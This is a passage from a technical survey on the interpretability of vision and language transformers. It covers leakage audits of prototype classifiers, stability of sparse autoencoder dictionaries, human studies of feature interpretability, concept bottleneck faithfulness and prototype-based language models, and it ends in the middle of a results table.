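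| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 | 1.7 | 11.6 | 0.04 |
| IsoPartFormer | 92.6 (full attention) | – | 91.9 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 0.94 |

Every classifier except SOP lost at least 32 points of accuracy when its regions could no longer exchange information, and ProtoViT fell almost to chance. The four prototype classifiers also kept more than 80% of a part's evidence after that part's pixels were removed. The contributions they assigned to parts poorly predicted the effect of removing a part.

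### Leakage or unfamiliar input?

A transformer trained on whole photographs might fail when given only the few tokens that show a beak, even if it normally relies on the beak, because its training included no such isolated inputs. Tomczyk and colleagues ran several controls that only partly resolve this objection.

The procedure itself does little harm. When the whole image counted as a single region, Zhu's model kept its accuracy of 89.2% and ProtoViT kept its 82.5%. With all the bird regions merged into one, Zhu's model still reached 87.8%, but its accuracy fell steadily to 56.5% as the number of separate regions rose to five. This model therefore relies little on the background but heavily on the exchange of information between parts of the bird. However, splitting the same patches into five compact chunks, without regard to the prototypes, also lowered accuracy, to 64.3%. Tomczyk and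 colleagues conclude that no choice of regions avoids the loss. The result is equally consistent with any fragment being hard for a network trained only on whole birds.

Retraining is more informative, because it lets a network get used to fragments. PDiscoFormer recovered to within four points of its original accuracy, so most of its collapse probably came from unfamiliar input. ProtoPNet and ProtoPFormer stayed 29 and 41 points below theirs. More training did not close the gap for Zhu's model. Retraining all twelve layers for 30 rounds brought it to 76.8%, below the 80.3% from retraining four, because it overfitted. But retraining shows what a design can do with isolated regions, which may differ from what the original network used. On photographs of aircraft, PDiscoFormer scored 84.7% after retraining on isolated regions, up from its original 50.6%, probably because the original version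 keeps its backbone frozen.

Region size explains much, but not all, of ProtoViT's near-total failure. Its regions are only a few patches each and together cover 16% of the image. When Tomczyk and colleagues isolated IsoPartFormer's larger parts instead, the retrained ProtoViT reached 44.8% accuracy rather than 15.4%. A released version trained on cropped photographs reached 68.6%, still 18 points below its normal accuracy. Tomczyk and colleagues warn against reading the loss of accuracy as the share of the decision that leaks.

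The percentages are also hard to compare between models, because "evidence" and "region" mean something different in each. For ProtoPNet and ProtoViT, the regions are the patches matched by the predicted class's prototypes, while PDiscoFormer uses its part maps and averages the evidence of the parts. ProtoPNet's regions cover the whole image. ProtoViT's cross-part change of 9.8% is probably low because its regions cover so little that removing the other regions leaves most of the bird in place. SOP's low values are also misleading, because its groups of patches overlap almost completely and so do not separate the parts.

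Tomczyk and colleagues gave Zhu's model a much larger backbone, DINOv2 ViT-g, and found that the isolated background was enough to classify 90.0% of 300 bird photographs, against 2.7% with the smaller backbone. They infer that the large network stores its evidence about the bird in background tokens, but the result does not support this, because an isolated background cannot receive any information from the bird through attention. It seems more likely that, with this backbone, the model's "background" patches include much of the bird.

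All the audited classifiers use transformers, so the audit cannot show that transformers leak more than convolutional networks. Removing tokens has no direct equivalent in a convolutional layer, whose filters need a complete grid. The two pixel measures would work on any network, but Tomczyk and colleagues did not apply them to a convolutional one.

### A classifier made of isolated parts

The clearest evidence about attention comes from IsoPartFormer, because Tomczyk and colleagues trained it both with and without full attention, using the same parts and the same kind of prototypes. The isolated version works as follows:

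1. Frozen DINOv2 features separate the bird from the background and divide it into up to six parts, without part labels. To make the parts more consistent, the method learns them together with 16 smaller sub-parts.
2. Each part passes through the transformer alone, with its own class token and with its position shifted to the centre of the grid. Only the last four of the 40 layers receive further training.
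3. Each pair of parts also passes through those last four layers together, which gives up to 15 pairs.
4. Every class has a learned prototype for each part and each pair, and the class score is the sum of all the comparisons.

For part $k$ with feature vector $f_k$, and for a pair $(u,v)$ with vector $f_{uv}$, the contributions to the score of class $c$ are

$$z_c^{(k)}=s\,w_k\big(\cos(f_k,P_{ck})-1\big),\qquad
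z_c^{(uv)}=\frac{s'}{|\mathcal E|}\big(\cos(f_{uv},Q_{c,uv})-1\big),$$

where $P_{ck}$ and $Q_{c,uv}$ are the prototypes, $w_k$ is the share of the bird that the part covers, $|\mathcal E|$ is the number of pairs, and $s$ and $s'$ are learned scales. A perfect match contributes zero and a poor match subtracts from the score. The explanation therefore compares the predicted class with the average of the next three. If $s=20$ and the head covers a quarter of the bird, a similarity of 0.9 contributes −0.5 to the predicted class. A similarity of 0.6 contributes −2.0 to each of its rivals, so the head adds 1.5 to the lead.

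The correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing its pixels was 0.31 with full attention and 0.90 with isolated parts. (The 0.94 in the table comes from removing the part's tokens, which avoids giving the network a replacement colour.) Tomczyk and colleagues also swapped single parts between birds of different species. With full attention, the new part still favoured the original species in 86% of the swaps and the donor's species in 11%. With isolated parts, the figures were 3% and 65%. Unlike the audit of the older classifiers, which used fragments they had not been trained on, this comparison gave each version the kind of input it had been trained on.

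Isolation lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on the birds, 3.1 on aircraft and 1.7 on cars, compared with the full-attention version. IsoPartFormer scored between 0.2 and 1.8 points below an ordinary classifier on the same backbone and needs about 3.5 times as much computation per image, mostly to find the bird and its parts. The pairs raised accuracy by 0.8 points before the final training, but attention between the two parts of a pair seems unnecessary. A version that blocked it scored the same 91.8% on the birds, so the benefit of a pair comes from the joint appearance of its two parts.

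The guarantee holds only once the parts are fixed. The step that finds them uses the whole image, so editing the image can change which parts it finds. When Tomczyk and colleagues found the parts again after each removal, the correlation fell from 0.93 to 0.62, although for the full-attention version it fell from 0.37 to 0.06. A foreign background changed the prediction for 21.5% of the images, slightly more than the 18.5% with full attention. IsoPartFormer also has no projection step. Its prototypes are learned vectors, illustrated with the nearest parts of training images, so they would not meet Ma and colleagues' standard for a well-defined prototype.

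Tomczyk and colleagues tested the explanations in a pilot study with 33 participants, modelled on the HIVE experiments. For each method, participants picked the correct species from four explanations in 99 trials and judged whether a prediction was right in another 99.

| Method | Correct species picked (%) | Model's own answer picked (%) | Wrong predictions believed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 40.4 | 38.4 | 42.9 |
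| ProtoViT | 39.4 | 46.5 | 56.0 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3 | 33.3 | 76.0 |
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4 | 51.5 | 59.2 |

IsoPartFormer came first in the first two columns, but its lead in picking the species was statistically significant only against PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02, uncorrected for multiple comparisons), not against GradCAM (p = 0.81). GradCAM's heatmaps were the most useful for judging predictions, with a balanced accuracy of 64.6%, compared with 53.4% for IsoPartFormer and 50% for guessing.

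## How are concepts found or built into vision transformers?

Attention mixes information between patches, but this harms concept explanations less than prototypes because a concept such as "striped" need not belong to one place in an image. However, CRAFT, which splits a network's activations into a few additive concepts, works only if no activation is negative, and a transformer's activations can be positive or negative. Much recent work therefore replaces CRAFT's factorisation with a sparse autoencoder, which finds concept directions in a trained transformer. Other researchers instead build a layer of named concepts into the network.

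### From factorisation to sparse autoencoders

CRAFT's non-negative factorisation suits a layer that ends in ReLU, where zero means a pattern is absent and a larger number means more of it. Transformer activations can also be negative, and a negative value can carry as much information as a positive value of the same size. The factorisation would lose every negative value because it approximates activations with sums of non-negative products, which are never below zero.

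Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that CRAFT's constraint is one choice among several. They wrote the common discovery methods as a single problem called dictionary learning:

$$(U^\star,V^\star)=\underset{U,\,V}{\arg\min}\;\lVert A-UV^{\top}\rVert_F^2 .$$

As in CRAFT, the columns of $V$ are the concepts and $U$ holds their amounts. The methods differ only in their constraints.

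| Method | Constraint | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| K-means (ACE) | Each row of $U$ contains a single 1 | One concept per input |
| Principal component analysis | $V^{\top}V=I$ | Perpendicular concepts, nearly all active at once |
| Non-negative factorisation (CRAFT) | $U\ge 0$, $V\ge 0$ | Additive parts, but only for non-negative activations |
| Sparse autoencoder | A network computes $U$ from $A$, with few non-zero entries | A few active concepts from a large dictionary |

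Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared principal component analysis, non-negative factorisation and k-means on convolutional networks. On ResNet-50, principal component analysis reconstructed the activations best, with a relative error of 0.54, against 0.57 for non-negative factorisation and 0.66 for k-means, but its concepts varied the most across subsets of the images.

A transformer needs only half of CRAFT's constraint. The amounts in $U$ should stay non-negative so that a user can read them as "how much", but the directions in $V$ can have entries of either sign. Sparse autoencoders work this way. The most common kind, from *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), computes

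$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}},$$

where $x$ is one token and TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Training minimises $\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2$, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ become the concept directions. Older versions use ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the activations in place of TopK.

In an invented example, a token has the values (3, −4), and the dictionary contains "beak" (0.6, −0.8), "wing" (1, 0) and "sky" (0, 1). If the encoder takes the dot product of the token with each direction, the scores are 5, 3 and −4. With $k=1$, only "beak" remains, and 5 × (0.6, −0.8) gives back (3, −4) exactly. The dictionary deliberately holds more concepts than the token has values, because networks seem to store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the directions overlap.

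Real dictionaries are much larger. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues trained autoencoders on the patch tokens that six vision transformers produced for about 1.28 million ImageNet pictures. For most of these models, a token has 768 numbers and the dictionary has 7,680 directions, of which 38 can be active at once. The reconstructions captured 71% to 90% of the variance.

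Some directions may "die" during training, which means that they never activate on any input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes two ways this happens: a feature's score may always be negative, or under TopK it may always lose to stronger competitors. The paper's own explanation for many deaths is that a few dimensions of the activations have unusually large values. The usual remedy is an extra loss, which *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) writes as

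$$L_{\text{aux}}=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\lVert e_i-\hat e_i\rVert^2,\qquad e=x-\hat x,\qquad \hat e=W_{\text{dec}}z_{\text{dead}}+b_{\text{dec}} .$$

This loss trains the dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed, so they receive a training signal again. With it, almost no features were dead at the end of training in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, and at most 2.5% were dead in Colin and colleagues' dictionaries.

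An image has about 200 patch tokens, and a concept can be weakly active in many of them. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) argues that the reliable signal for a concept is in the few tokens where the concept is most active. *ConEx* (2026) avoids dictionaries by using a vision-language model to propose concepts and a segmentation model to locate them. It reports more faithful concepts than ACE and two later methods on both vision transformers and convolutional networks.

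### Dictionaries that change from run to run

Sparse autoencoders reconstruct a transformer's activations much better than the older methods. On DINOv2, a TopK autoencoder with 2,000 concepts explained 89.5% of the variance, compared with 67.4% for a factorisation that allows signed directions (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025, *Archetypal SAE*).

The autoencoder was much less stable. When Fel, Lubana and colleagues trained it again on the same data with a different random seed, they got a different dictionary. To measure this, they paired the concepts of the two dictionaries $D$ and $D'$ as well as possible and averaged the cosine similarity over the $n$ pairs:

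$$\text{Stability}(D,D')=\max_{\pi}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\big(D_i,\,D'_{\pi(i)}\big).$$

The TopK autoencoder scored 0.54 and the signed factorisation 0.93. In one example, the second most important concept for "rabbit" in one run had no good counterpart in the other run. An explanation based on this concept would depend on the random seed, even with the same transformer.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret the average similarity of 0.54 as a first sign that half of the concepts reappear in a new run and half are replaced. The same average would also result if every concept's direction turned by about 57 degrees. Colin and colleagues counted how many features had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.5 in a second dictionary, and found 84% for DINOv2 and 50% for CLIP. Many DINOv2 concepts may therefore shift rather than disappear, although this count allows several features to share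 one counterpart.

The Archetypal SAE makes the dictionary more stable by tying it to the data. It first summarises the activations by 32,000 cluster centres $C$, and then builds every concept as a mixture of them:

$$D=WC+\Lambda,\qquad W\ge 0,\quad W\mathbf 1=\mathbf 1,\quad \lVert\Lambda\rVert^2\le\delta .$$

Each row of $W$ contains shares that add up to one, so without $\Lambda$ every concept would lie among real activations. The small correction $\Lambda$ lets concepts move slightly outside them. The method ties concepts to data more loosely than ProtoPNet's projection does, because a mixture of cluster centres need not resemble any single patch. With the correction, stability rose to 0.93 and the variance explained stayed at 89.3%. Part of the improvement may come from the starting point. The published code first places each concept on one cluster centre, so runs with the same centres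 start from the same dictionary.

A stable dictionary could still be wrong in the same way every time, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues added two tests. The first measures how closely the best-matching concept aligns with the direction that the final layer uses for each class. For a supervised vision transformer and a dictionary of 32,000 concepts, the average alignment rose from 0.29 with TopK to 0.50 with the archetypal version. The second uses collages of four objects and checks whether any single concept is active exactly when a given object is present. On DINOv2, TopK reached 81% accuracy and the archetypal version 94%. If the four objects come from a set of 20, a concept that never activates is right 80% of the time, almost as often as TopK.

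A set of 16,000 archetypal concepts in DINOv2 included one for the shadows of dogs and one that responded to barbers but not to their customers. The barber concept must use context from outside the person's own patches, since a barber and a customer can look alike.

### Can people recognise the features?

Someone still has to look at a feature and decide what it represents. Earlier studies tested how well people can do this by showing them images that strongly activate a feature and images that barely do, then asking which of two new images activates it. One such study found ResNet-50 easier to interpret than the transformer ViT-B/32, with participants answering correctly 83% and 80% of the time, respectively.

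Colin and colleagues suspected that people can solve this task by elimination, without knowing what the feature responds to. If the weakly activating images all show corn, for example, the answer is probably the picture without corn. They repeated the task for both networks but replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the feature. Without elimination, participants should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 (62 participants) and 53.6% for ViT-B/32 (46 participants). Relative to these baselines, the earlier result reverses: the transformer is about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 about 23. But this three-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the baselines, so it is safer to conclude that the earlier study is not good evidence that a transformer's units are harder to read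 than a convolutional network's.

Colin and colleagues designed two tasks without answer options for their main study and applied them to six transformers: two trained on labelled images (ViT-S and ViT-B), two trained on images alone (DINOv2 and DINOv3), and two trained on images with text (CLIP and SigLIP). For each model, they selected the three autoencoder features that mattered most for classifying each of 559 ImageNet pictures, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different features per model. For every feature, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, with heatmaps of where it is active in them.

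In the pointing task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. Let $p$ be the share of heatmap pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share with a value below the heatmap's average. The score is

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu,\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

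A click on a pixel of average value scores 0.5, whether the feature covers a small spot or half of the picture. If 80% of the pixels have values below the average and the clicked pixel has a higher value than 95% of all pixels, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20 = 0.875.

In the naming task, participants described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. *Plausibility* is the CLIP similarity between a description and the most active regions of the nine photographs, where chance level is 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. About 440 people took part, and the analysis covers about 13,400 answers from the 377 who passed the quality checks.

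| Model | Localisability (%) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The supervised ViT-B did better than all four newer models of the same size on the pointing task and on both measures of naming. Participants felt most confident about DINOv2's features, yet they were worst at locating those features and agreed least on what they were, so ratings of clarity can be misleading. Many of the prototype classifiers and dictionaries described earlier use DINOv2 as their backbone.

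Accuracy on ImageNet did not predict how well people understood a model, and neither did performance on segmentation. The best predictor was locality, meaning how concentrated a feature's heatmap is. For a heatmap $x$ with $n$ pixels, Colin and colleagues measured it as

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1},$$

which is 0 for an even heatmap and 1 if a single pixel holds everything. Across the models, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with localisability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. DINOv3 fits the pattern, since its training explicitly promotes local features and it scored almost nine points above DINOv2 on the pointing task. Similarity between a model's broad categories and people's, such as judging a buffalo closer to a spider than to grass, also predicted localisability (0.84).

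These correlations rest on six data points, and Colin and colleagues acknowledge that locality and broad similarity may vary together. The plausibility score may also favour local features, because it uses small crops around the point of highest activation, which capture a compact feature better than a diffuse one. The comparison of training methods may similarly favour models trained on labels, because the study selected features for their role in classifying ImageNet. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP.

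The instability of the dictionaries had little effect on the results. Counting only features that reappeared in a second training run changed each model's localisability by at most 3.3 points.

### What the features are good for

In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested whether autoencoder features help in tasks other than explanation. They trained autoencoders on the summary vector that each of three image encoders produces (the class token, in a transformer) and fitted a linear classifier to the resulting features. They then tested it on ImageNet and on unusual pictures of the same classes.

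| Features | ImageNet (%) | Sketches (%) | Hard photographs (%) | Art (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 | 62.2 | 58.2 | 75.2 |
| DINOv2 with autoencoder | 83.8 | 63.4 | 61.8 | 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 53.5 | 42.1 | 57.5 |
| CLIP with autoencoder | 81.9 | 53.8 | 39.6 | 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 | 28.8 | 5.0 | 27.3 |
| ResNet with autoencoder | 78.3 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that the features improve generalisation to new kinds of images, but the table only partly supports this. DINOv2 gained 3.6 points on hard photographs but lost 8.8 on paintings, cartoons and sculptures. The convolutional ResNet lost accuracy everywhere.

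Olson and colleagues have stronger evidence that the features capture meaningful groups. ImageNet's classes belong to a hierarchy in which, for example, orcas and grey whales are both whales. For each feature, they took the classes that activate it, found the smallest category containing all of them, and computed the share of that category's classes that the feature covers. Across the 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of the 491,520 autoencoder features they examined, only about 0.1%, covered more than 99% of their category. By comparison, 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the network's own units did so. A feature that responds to a single class scores 100% automatically, but 90 features in layer 36 fully covered a category of several classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments or warships.

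Features can also be used for steering, which means changing an output by strengthening a concept. *Beyond Interpretability* (Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses steering to improve CLIP's image classification without labels. The method encodes an image's class token $x$, multiplies all its active features by a factor $\gamma>1$, and adds the resulting change to $x$ with a weight $\lambda$. Accuracy rose by up to 4.1 points on 100 everyday classes and by about one point on the birds.

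This gain says little about individual concepts, as Chatzoudis and colleagues' own derivation makes clear. With $\alpha=\lambda(\gamma-1)$, the steered vector before rescaling is

$$x+\alpha(x-b)+\alpha(\hat x-x),$$

where $b$ is roughly the average of all images and $\hat x$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction. If the reconstruction were perfect, the last term would vanish and the method would simply push each image away from the average. No dictionary of concepts is necessary for that. Choosing which features to amplify with the help of similar, correctly labelled images raised accuracy by up to 21.4 points, but steering CLIP's ordinary vectors with the same images gave 20.2.

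When Chatzoudis and colleagues replaced CLIP's vectors with autoencoder reconstructions in this experiment, accuracy mostly fell. For one CLIP model on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 200 classes, it fell by at least 17 points. This bears on faithfulness, because it shows that the part of the activation an autoencoder leaves out can matter a great deal to the prediction. They conclude that features good for reconstruction are not always the ones a task needs.

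### Attention to named concepts

The features of an autoencoder have no names until someone supplies them. The Concept Transformer of Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues (2022), in *Attention-Based Interpretability with Concept Transformers*, starts from names. It adds a final layer in which the image patches attend to a set of learned vectors, one for each concept. This is cross-attention: the queries come from the patches, and the keys and values come from the concepts. In its simplest form, the score of class $i$ is

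$$S_i=\frac1P\sum_{p=1}^{P}\sum_{c}\alpha_{pc}\,v_c^{(i)},$$

where $\alpha_{pc}$ is the attention of patch $p$ to concept $c$, and $v_c^{(i)}$ is the fixed contribution of that concept to the class. Suppose that the patches give "black wings" an average weight of 0.7 and "red belly" 0.3. If these concepts contribute 4 and −2 to the score for a crow, the total is 2.8 − 0.6 = 2.2. Because the sum is linear, a user can read off what each concept contributed. During training, an extra loss pushes the attention weights toward known relations between inputs and concepts, so that "black wings" means what its name suggests.

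The explanation matches the model's computation from the attention weights onward, but context leakage and concept leakage are both still possible. A patch on the head may attend to "black wings" because it received information from the wing, and the exact size of a weight can carry information about the class. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (2023) instead uses a memory module to extract concepts from the image features, and the network then attends to these learned concepts.

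### Concept labels from CLIP

Named concepts need labelled examples. LaBo and LF-CBM, two of the concept bottleneck models that Debole and colleagues tested, get their labels from CLIP. LaBo passes CLIP's scores directly to the final layer, while LF-CBM trains a projection from a frozen backbone to reproduce those scores.

Such bottlenecks can reach high accuracy even with meaningless concepts. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) replaced the concept directions with random vectors. On CIFAR-100, a set of 100 everyday classes, bottlenecks with real concepts did hardly better than random ones of the same size. They explain this with a proof for activations $a$ that lie in an $m$-dimensional space. With $K\ge m$ random vectors, the scores are $K$ weighted sums of $m$ unknowns, so a final layer can recover $a$ and classify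 as the original network did, without any restriction from the bottleneck.

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concepts themselves on synthetic pictures of single objects, such as a red striped square, grouped into 36 classes. They compared the trained final layer with a fixed rule that maps the true concepts to the right class.

| Source of concept labels | Concept accuracy (%) | Class accuracy, trained layer (%) | Class accuracy, true rule (%) |
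|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
| CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |
| True labels, but on unrelated pictures | 77 | 100 | 21 |

The trained layer classified almost perfectly in every case, so its accuracy did not reveal the errors. Grounding DINO's labels led to high concept accuracy, but class accuracy was near 2.8%, the level of random guessing. The detector often missed concepts that were present, and a model that wrongly predicts that a concept is absent can still be right about most concepts in a picture.

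The first row shows that random mistakes do little damage, because they cancel out in training. Systematic mistakes do not. If $\tilde c(x)$ is the automatic label, $c^*(x)$ the true one and $f(x)$ the backbone's features, the concept stays faithful when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde c(x)-c^*(x))\otimes f(x)\big]=0,$$

that is, when the errors are unrelated to anything the backbone represents. A labeller that reports a boat whenever it detects water violates this condition, and the "boat" concept then partly means water. The last row has a different cause. There the labels were correct, but the pictures used to teach "striped" looked nothing like the pictures to be classified. The same risk applies to the example images in TCAV.

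Most of the backbones in this study were convolutional, but the argument about random vectors doesn't depend on the architecture, and the labelling errors came from CLIP and DINOv3 vision transformers.

### Tying each concept to its place

Even a correctly predicted concept can come from the wrong part of the image. The Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model of Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025) tries to prevent this with a mixture of concepts and prototypes. Its backbone is the convolutional ResNet-50, and it uses a vision transformer only to label patches:

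1. GPT-4o, a language model, lists concepts that combine an attribute and a part, such as "black beak".
2. The method cuts the image into overlapping patches, and CLIP's vision transformer scores each patch separately against every concept.
3. Each concept has one prototype in the backbone's feature space. An auxiliary classification task trains the prototypes, and for each patch only those of the best-scoring concepts (seven for the birds) take part.
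4. A further loss compares two maps for every concept: where the backbone's features influence the concept score, and where they resemble the concept's prototype. Training pulls the two maps together.

CLIP processes each patch separately, so its label for a beak patch cannot depend on the wing. The prototypes only guide training, and the model makes its predictions through an ordinary bottleneck.

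Jeon and colleagues marked the parts in 300 images per dataset (100 for the skin diseases) and made heatmaps for the concept scores. They measured *inclusion*, the share of concepts whose highlighted area contains the right part. They also blacked out that part and recorded what share of the concept score remained.

| Dataset | Measure | LF-CBM (%) | VLG-CBM (%) | Locality-aware (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
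| Birds | Inclusion | 65.3 | 53.8 | 72.4 |
| Birds | Score remaining | 87.2 | 90.4 | 79.3 |
| Animals | Inclusion | 56.9 | 54.8 | 82.4 |
| Animals | Score remaining | 93.6 | 98.7 | 88.4 |
| Skin diseases | Inclusion | 86.6 | 64.8 | 84.6 |
| Skin diseases | Score remaining | 80.9 | 88.7 | 65.8 |

The largest gain was on cars, where inclusion rose from 38.3% with LF-CBM to 71.6%. On birds, part of the gain came from larger highlighted areas. They covered 51% of the marked box instead of 38%, but the overlap as a share of the combined area of highlight and box hardly changed (29.7% against 28.3%). Accuracy on birds was 75.2%, about three points below an ordinary ResNet-50.

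The deletion results are less encouraging. When the beak was blacked out, the score for a concept such as "black beak" kept about four fifths of its value on average. This figure somewhat overstates how much of the concept remained, because scores run from 0 to 1 and a completely uncertain model would give 0.5. But the model evidently still predicts much of the concept from the rest of the bird. On a transformer backbone, the same loss would align each concept with the right tokens but would not control what information those tokens had taken in from their neighbours.

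## What do concepts and prototypes look like in transformer language models?

Attention mixes information between text tokens just as it does between image patches, but with text there is no picture on which to check the result. A prototype explanation of a photograph can mark a bird's head with a rectangle, whereas the meaning of a sentence may depend on a single "not" or build up over a whole paragraph. Most text generators let each token attend only to the tokens before it, so the vector at the last position has to summarise everything so far. Unlike an image classifier, a text generator also makes a new prediction for every token it writes.

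Text classifiers avoid the second difficulty because they produce one label, and the first prototype networks for text were classifiers.

### Prototypes shown as training texts

*Proto-lm* (2023) follows ProtoPNet closely. A pretrained language model such as BERT turns every token of a text into a vector. An attention module weights the tokens and combines them into one vector $S$ for the whole text, and a prototype layer compares $S$ with learned prototypes, each of which belongs to a class. To show a prototype $p_j$ to a user, the method projects it onto the closest training text of the same class:

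$$p_j\leftarrow S_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\underset{i:\,y_i=\text{class}(j)}{\arg\min}\;\lVert S_i-p_j\rVert .$$

The user sees that text together with the words that received the most attention. Suppose a film review reads "The plot drags, but the acting is superb". If "acting" and "superb" receive most of the attention, the explanation might pair it with a training review that praises a performance. Highlighted words have the same weakness as a highlighted image patch. BERT's own attention has already mixed "drags" and "but" into the vector for "superb", so part of the evidence may come from words that the explanation doesn't highlight.

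On seven tasks, including classifying the sentiment of film reviews and judging whether one sentence follows from another, *Proto-lm* was nearly as accurate as the plain language models, or more accurate. The paper concludes that interpretability does not reduce performance here. However, accuracy is weak evidence that the explanations are good, since a bird classifier with car prototypes was also nearly as accurate as the original.

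Because a single vector is a crude summary of a long text, *ProtoryNet* (2020) matches each sentence to a prototype and classifies the text by its trajectory, the order in which the prototypes appear. A text that moves from complaint to praise therefore gets a different explanation from one that moves the other way.

### Two meanings of "prototype" in text generators

Two systems from 2026 bring prototypes to text generation. The earlier one has little in common with ProtoPNet. Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Transformer*, replace self-attention with 32 learned vectors, each of which opens a channel from earlier tokens to later ones. At position $i$, channel $k$ holds a weighted average of the earlier tokens $x_j$:

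$$m_k(i)=\frac{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{jk}\,Vx_j}{\sum_{j<i}\beta_k^{\,i-j}\,w_{jk}},\qquad w_{jk}=\mathrm{softmax}_k\big(x_j\cdot P_k/\tau\big).$$

Here $w_{jk}$ measures how well token $j$ matches prototype $P_k$ compared with the other prototypes, $V$ is a learned map, $\tau$ is a learned temperature, and $\beta_k$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast older tokens lose weight in the channel. If $\beta_k=0.5$, a token two steps back with a match of 0.8 gets weight 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2, and the latest token with a match of 0.2 gets 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The older token therefore makes up two thirds of the average. Token $i$ then takes information from the channels whose prototypes it resembles.

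Unrelated meanings in the same channel would be averaged together. Yordanov and colleagues argue that this pushes each prototype to specialise, and they find prototypes for nameable concepts such as "woman". But such a vector is not tied to any training example, so it is closer to a concept direction than to a prototype in ProtoPNet's sense.

The design also reduces accuracy. The prototype model's perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction loss, so lower is better) was 29.5, against 25.8 for an ordinary transformer with the same depth, width and training data. In a smaller setting with contexts of 2,048 tokens, the gap was much wider, at 83.0 against 61.9. The prototype model's generated texts nevertheless received a higher Elo rating from a language-model judge, 1021 against 975.

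Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, stay closer to "this looks like that". Copying ProtoPNet directly would require a weight between every prototype and every token in the vocabulary. With 16,384 prototypes and GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, that makes 823 million weights, more than half the size of their largest model. Their design, PRISM, keeps the ordinary output layer $W$ and places the prototypes in front of it. The final vector $z$ at each position activates at most $k$ prototypes, according to cosine similarity, and the network splits $z$ into their weighted sum and a residual $r$:

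$$z=\sum_{i\in\text{active}}a_i\,p_i+r,\qquad \text{logits}=Wz=\sum_{i\in\text{active}}a_i\,(Wp_i)+Wr .$$

Every prototype thus has a fixed list of tokens, $Wp_i$, that it makes more or less likely. For the sentence "it can be fixed with a little ...", one prototype favoured "bit", another "help" and "work", and a third "love", "care" and "effort". The user can also look up the training passages that activate each prototype most.

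### Does the residual make the prototypes optional?

The decomposition is exact only because the residual is defined as whatever the prototypes leave over. Suppose two prototypes with activations 0.8 and 0.5 contribute 3 and 2 per unit to the logit of "help", and the residual adds 0.4. The total is 2.4 + 1.0 + 0.4 = 3.8. If an analyst deletes the first prototype and keeps the residual fixed, the logit drops to 1.4. If the network recomputes the residual, it rises to 2.8 and the logit stays at 3.8. Koh and colleagues' concept bottleneck has no residual that could compensate for a deleted concept in this way.

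Ley and colleagues therefore measured how much removing either part raises the prediction loss. They used a 124-million-parameter model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In the table, "closeness" is the average cosine similarity between a prototype and the nearest real token vector, and "rank" is the correct next token's position in the lists of the prototypes that support it (lower is better).

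| Version | Loss | Closeness | Rise without residual | Rise without prototypes | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering losses, 16 active | 1.244 | 0.179 | 0.610 | 7.921 | 61.6 |
| Standard, 16 active | 1.251 | 0.987 | 0.636 | 8.076 | 15.4 |
| Standard, 8 active | 1.253 | 0.989 | 0.951 | 7.565 | 5.3 |
| Standard, 64 active | 1.246 | 0.987 | 0.196 | 8.935 | 43.1 |

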